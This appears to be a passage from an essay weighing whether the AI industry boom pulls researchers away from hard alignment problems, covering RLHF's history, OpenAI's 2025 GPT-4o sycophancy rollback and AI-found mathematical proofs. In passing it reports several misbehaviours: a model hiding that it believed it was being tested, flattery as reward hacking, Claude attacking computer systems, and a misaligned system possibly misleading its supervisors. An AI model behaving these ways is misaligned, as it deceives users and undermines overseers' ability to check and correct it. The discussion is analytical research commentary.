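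Part of his explanation was selection. Suppose 200 people enter the field, 100 to work on a hard problem and 100 on easy ones. Within a year, 10% of the first group and 50% of the second have results, and only they can get another grant or a job. That leaves 10 people on the hard problem and 50 on the easy ones. After another year at the same rates, one person is left on the hard problem and 25 on the easy ones. The share working on the hard problem has fallen from half to 4%, although nobody has changed topic and no funder has set out to favour easy work.

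Wentworth also thought that individual researchers tend to avoid hard problems. A researcher starts on one, gets stuck, and switches to a related problem where progress is possible, which she may sincerely believe serves the same purpose. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with more technical training, around the level of a recent physics PhD, and keeping them somewhat apart from the rest of the field.

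One reply compared his argument to the old complaint that neural networks dealt only with the surface of language and were making no progress on its essence. The networks kept improving anyway, and the supposed essence became harder to identify. Church's history of computational linguistics supports this reply to some extent, since many of the hard problems it lists yielded to methods not designed to solve them. But engineers could see whether a translation was good, whereas nobody can yet check in the same way whether a method would align a system far more capable than people.

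Other researchers reject the premise that AI safety has one hard problem at its centre. They expect many modest measures to reduce the risk a great deal, and point out that most progress happens this way. Researchers who believe this aren't avoiding a hard problem by doing applied work. They disagree with Wentworth about whether modest measures will still work on much more capable systems, and statistics about what researchers do can't settle that question.

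Google DeepMind's team suspects that researchers' tastes are biased in the opposite direction. It thinks interpretability researchers are too fond of elegant methods and give curiosity-driven basic science more attention than it deserves because they enjoy it. Both biases may exist, since researchers with secure posts can follow their tastes, while beginners who need a new grant every year have to produce results.

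Critics of the pragmatic approach object that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's mechanics. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and thinks some of the field should do it. It also acknowledges that measurable tasks can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model when it openly says it should lie would do well on a simple test but miss strategic deception.

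The blog post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the measurable goal ends up displacing the goal of understanding. Research aimed at understanding has disadvantages that simpler methods don't. If both kinds of research are judged by performance on the same task, whatever scores well survives, even if it explains little.

The blog post's example is a tool from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model describes the original model's internal activity in words, another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description, and the two are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. In tests before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The blog post objects that nobody can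 trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, which helps with the second objection more than the first.

### Comparing dates and employers

The table lists the main changes in the order they happened.

| Change | Date | Where it happened | Selling AI models at the time? |
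|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers turn to experiments | From about 2015 | Mainly OpenAI, then a non-profit, and DeepMind | No |
| MIRI gives up on its main research programme | 2020 | Non-profit | No |
| Donors turn towards research on large neural networks | 2020–2021 | Foundations | No |
| MIRI ends most technical research | 2024 | Non-profit | No |
| Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering as its main goal | 2025 | Company | Yes |
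| Anthropic gives priority to work useful within 18 months | 2025–2026 | Company | Yes |

The move away from theory began before the boom and affected organisations that had nothing to sell, so high pay at companies can't be the main reason for those early changes. Disappointing results and better models explain them more easily.

The commercial explanation fits the later cases better. Google DeepMind's researchers had the impression that most people in interpretability still preferred curiosity-driven basic science, though they found this hard to judge. Conceptual work also continues outside the companies. For example, in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, written during a research fellowship, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) asks what should count as a circuit in a neural network. If companies did move further than everyone else, commercial pressure could explain it, but so could their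 access to the newest models and having to deal with those models' failures. Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability researchers changed direction at each kind of employer, and even that count would not fully separate these causes.

The boom also contributes to most of the other causes. Investment pays for larger models, which give researchers more to study and can make very capable AI seem closer. Products cause incidents that companies have to investigate and governments want to prevent. A popular field attracts more beginners who need quick results. The boom could therefore have caused much of the recent shift even if no researcher moved for the money.

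Researchers' reasons for leaving alignment theory affect what a funder could do to bring them back. A better salary might persuade someone who left for higher pay, but it would do little to persuade someone who thinks the theory can't be ready in time, or who spent years on it and no longer believes it will work.

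## Whether work on products helps to solve the open problems

Researchers who leave an open problem to work on products may still help to solve it. The fourth premise is that they don't help enough to make up for the work they would otherwise have done. RLHF is a good test of this because its developers hoped it would lead to ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge, and companies soon built it into their chatbots.

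### From human ratings to a product

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

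One of his proposed remedies was *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, and the results help to train a better assistant. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on human judgements would be too expensive, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He wanted to show them that this basic method was practical.

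Christiano planned to have a version of RLHF for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. This schedule was far too optimistic, and OpenAI didn't finish its first RLHF project on language models until 2019. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. By then, some of his colleagues were applying RLHF to products.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the result, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 called InstructGPT. They trained it in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

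1. The contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
3. The language model answered more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model produced in the first step.

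The reward model turns rankings into scores by predicting the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly.

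GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it responded with four multiple-choice answers, as if continuing an exam paper. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training, explained the list. Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and its extra training took less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's original training.

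InstructGPT also followed some instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training data contained few examples of either. Why a model generalizes to tasks that are rare in its training data is a foundational question, and product work had given researchers a good example to study.

### Did RLHF help with the harder problem?

Christiano still defended the work in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder parts of alignment until someone has implemented the basic solution. Debate and similar proposals need many of the same components as RLHF, especially a model that learns from expensive human judgements. Researchers can also learn from a success what they don't need to work on. Much of the earlier research on alignment mattered only if learning from people required far too many examples, and InstructGPT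 needed only tens of thousands of prompts.

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021, argues instead in *What just happened?* that the label "alignment" allowed safety-minded researchers to build more capable AI while believing, or at least saying, that they were making it safer. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people who called themselves alignment researchers helped make language models larger, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn them into assistants. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later said of the raw models, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

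Anthropic's first paper presented its assistant as a way to work directly on alignment. Ngo objects that its researchers were inventing the kind of system they then proposed to align. He thinks people can easily find reasons why almost any project might reduce the risks from AI, and that money and prestige influence which reasons they find convincing. He includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. If he is right, a boom can draw people away from an open problem without their noticing, because their work keeps the same name.

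Christiano and one of his critics, Oliver Habryka, also disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Habryka replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

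Ngo cites the success of the 1.3-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, and says the larger model it beat had learned from human-written answers. But Ouyang and colleagues compared it with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. In their tests, imitating the contractors' answers clearly improved the models, and RLHF improved them further. The results show that RLHF made the models more useful, but not whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without it.

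Christiano also argues that holding RLHF back would have made AI progress slower at first and more abrupt later, once people realised what the models could do. Ngo replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more later, and that people have used similar arguments to defend speeding up almost every part of AI development. The disagreement matters for the fourth premise because, if RLHF brought very capable AI closer, it also left less time to solve the problems it was supposed to lead researchers to.

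Ngo's most relevant criticism is that researchers mostly never took the promised next step in supervising AI. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on it at OpenAI, and neither got very far. At Anthropic, researchers had AI systems do more of the judging. His criticism seems a little harsh, since OpenAI researchers had used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books, a task that is hard for a person to check, and conferences now publish a fair amount of work on scalable oversight. But nobody has shown that these methods would work on a system far more capable than its supervisors.

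RLHF works best where people can recognise a good answer. A contractor rating answers can tell whether a one-page summary is accurate but may miss a hidden flaw in a power grid design, in which case training will favour the design that looks best. The method also can't establish whether a model has good aims or just behaves well when it expects someone to rate it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they weren't directly addressing the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

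Two leaders of the early work have since returned to theory. Christiano did so when he left OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who started the language-model team there, now leads Resolution. Their experience with RLHF may help them, but their choices suggest they didn't expect product work to be enough.

### What failures in use have taught

Products can also reveal problems that developers missed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

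According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This could happen, for example, if training combined a main score with a score for user approval and favoured the reply with the higher total.

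| | Main score | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering reply | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The candid reply scores higher until user approval counts for about 29% of the total. Two changes that each add 20 points to the weight of user approval would look harmless if the company tested them separately, but together they would make the model flatter people.

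OpenAI responded mostly with patches. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its statement at the time of the withdrawal, the company promised to change the model's training and standing instructions and to add more guardrails. It later added tests for flattery and said that such behaviour could block a release. These measures make the same mistake less likely, but they don't show how to design a reward that remains reliable as models get better at pleasing people.

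The general lesson was also not new. Christiano had written two years earlier that some outputs look fine to the people rating them but are actually bad. The episode was still a striking example of this, and it showed that real users can be a poor safeguard. Some expert testers thought the update's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users who had tried it before its release and liked it.

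Flattery is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. In a milder case, InstructGPT sometimes gave long, cautious answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility. They proposed collecting and training on examples that expose the fault, which again would fix one behaviour without explaining when a model will exploit its reward.

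Other failures have led to more general research. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, investigated why Claude had attacked real computer systems, and the team's tools for describing a model's internal activity in words should be useful for many kinds of misbehaviour. But as with Langmuir and Edison, somebody needs time to pursue such a puzzle after the company has fixed the product.

### AI systems that solve open problems

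Mathematics provides much stronger evidence against the fourth premise. Companies whose business is selling AI models have now built models that can solve foundational problems.

*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, but proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros satisfy it, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

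On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after volunteers had established four things:

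1. Lean's mathematical library states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in the library.
4. Several independent proof-checking programs accept every step.

OpenAI had already released results on 372 open problems in October, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Leech and his coauthors very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. At $1,000 each, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million, not counting the cost of building the model. The Alignment Project's grants came to several times as much.

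In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggested counting solutions to well-known lists of open problems as a crude measure of progress. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, later ranked problems by how often papers mentioned them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI systems' results among the top 300 problems, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

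At least for problems like these, applied work has probably more than made up for any mathematicians the boom drew away. Alpöge works for an AI company, so a count of mathematicians at universities would leave him out. The models he used were internal rather than products, but probably no one would pay to develop such models without the prospect of selling them.

Some mathematicians object that a solution is not the same as understanding. Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University trusted the computer's check of the Riemann proof but told the Associated Press that he did not understand the proof yet. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read it, criticised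 it and used it. They worry that there will be too many proofs for anyone to absorb.

This seems too pessimistic, because people can study a proof after a computer has found it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned that a technique from his own work had helped to solve two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

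Sauer's example also shows that the models draw on earlier human research. They could eventually use up the best questions. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, warns that good open problems could become scarce even though anyone can invent new problems. For example, someone could ask for a very distant digit of pi but would learn little from the answer. If a boom reduces the number of people who develop new ideas and questions, the damage might appear only after the models have worked through the existing ones.

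### Problems without a reliable check

The first of the Lean community's four checks would be the hardest to carry out for alignment. Mathematicians were able to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof, but nobody has an agreed formal statement of what it would mean for a system much more capable than people to pursue what people intend. A computer could verify a proof about alignment even if the proof used the wrong definition.

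AI is also less impressive at research that people have to judge for themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the everyday work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, including planning research projects. They argue that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade. The two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

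In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses would be a serious handicap in alignment theory, where much of the work is deciding which question to ask. But they may not last. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month, to about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2.

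Companies have begun to automate some safety research, including Anthropic's attempts to break through its own filters. A successful attack on a filter is easy to recognise. It is harder for people to judge whether an AI system's theory of how to supervise its successors is right, and a system with the wrong aims might mislead them. RLHF did not solve this problem.

Ngo reports that Anthropic pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, and he expects this to speed up AI development more than its supporters think. This work takes much the same skills as making models more capable. He suggests that someone who had tried it a few years earlier might well have invented reasoning models. Automating this research could therefore bring dangerous systems closer while also helping researchers prepare for them.

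Whether AI makes up for lost researchers depends partly on how much of the work on a problem it can do. Suppose a problem would take a group ten years, six to work out the right question and four to prove and test the answer. A boom takes away half the group, so the first part takes twelve years, but AI does the second part 20 times faster than the full group would have. The total is 12.2 years, longer than the original ten. If the first part had needed four years and the second six, the total with the boom would be 8.3 years. In this example, the boom shortens the total time if the part that AI can't do is less than about 49% of the original work.

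The boom is likely to help most with problems that are already stated precisely and that a computer or an experiment can check. Some alignment questions are like this, such as whether a proposed training method has a certain mathematical property. Interpretability should benefit too, since researchers can alter a network and see whether it behaves as their explanation predicts. Companies also have a reason to study failures that embarrass them or drive away customers.

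Work on products is much less likely to help researchers decide what an aligned system should be trying to do, or find out how people can supervise work they don't understand. A wrong answer to either question could look right for years and could improve a product during that time. For these problems, the fourth premise still seems more likely true than false, although it will weaken if AI systems learn to ask good questions and people find reliable ways to judge their answers.
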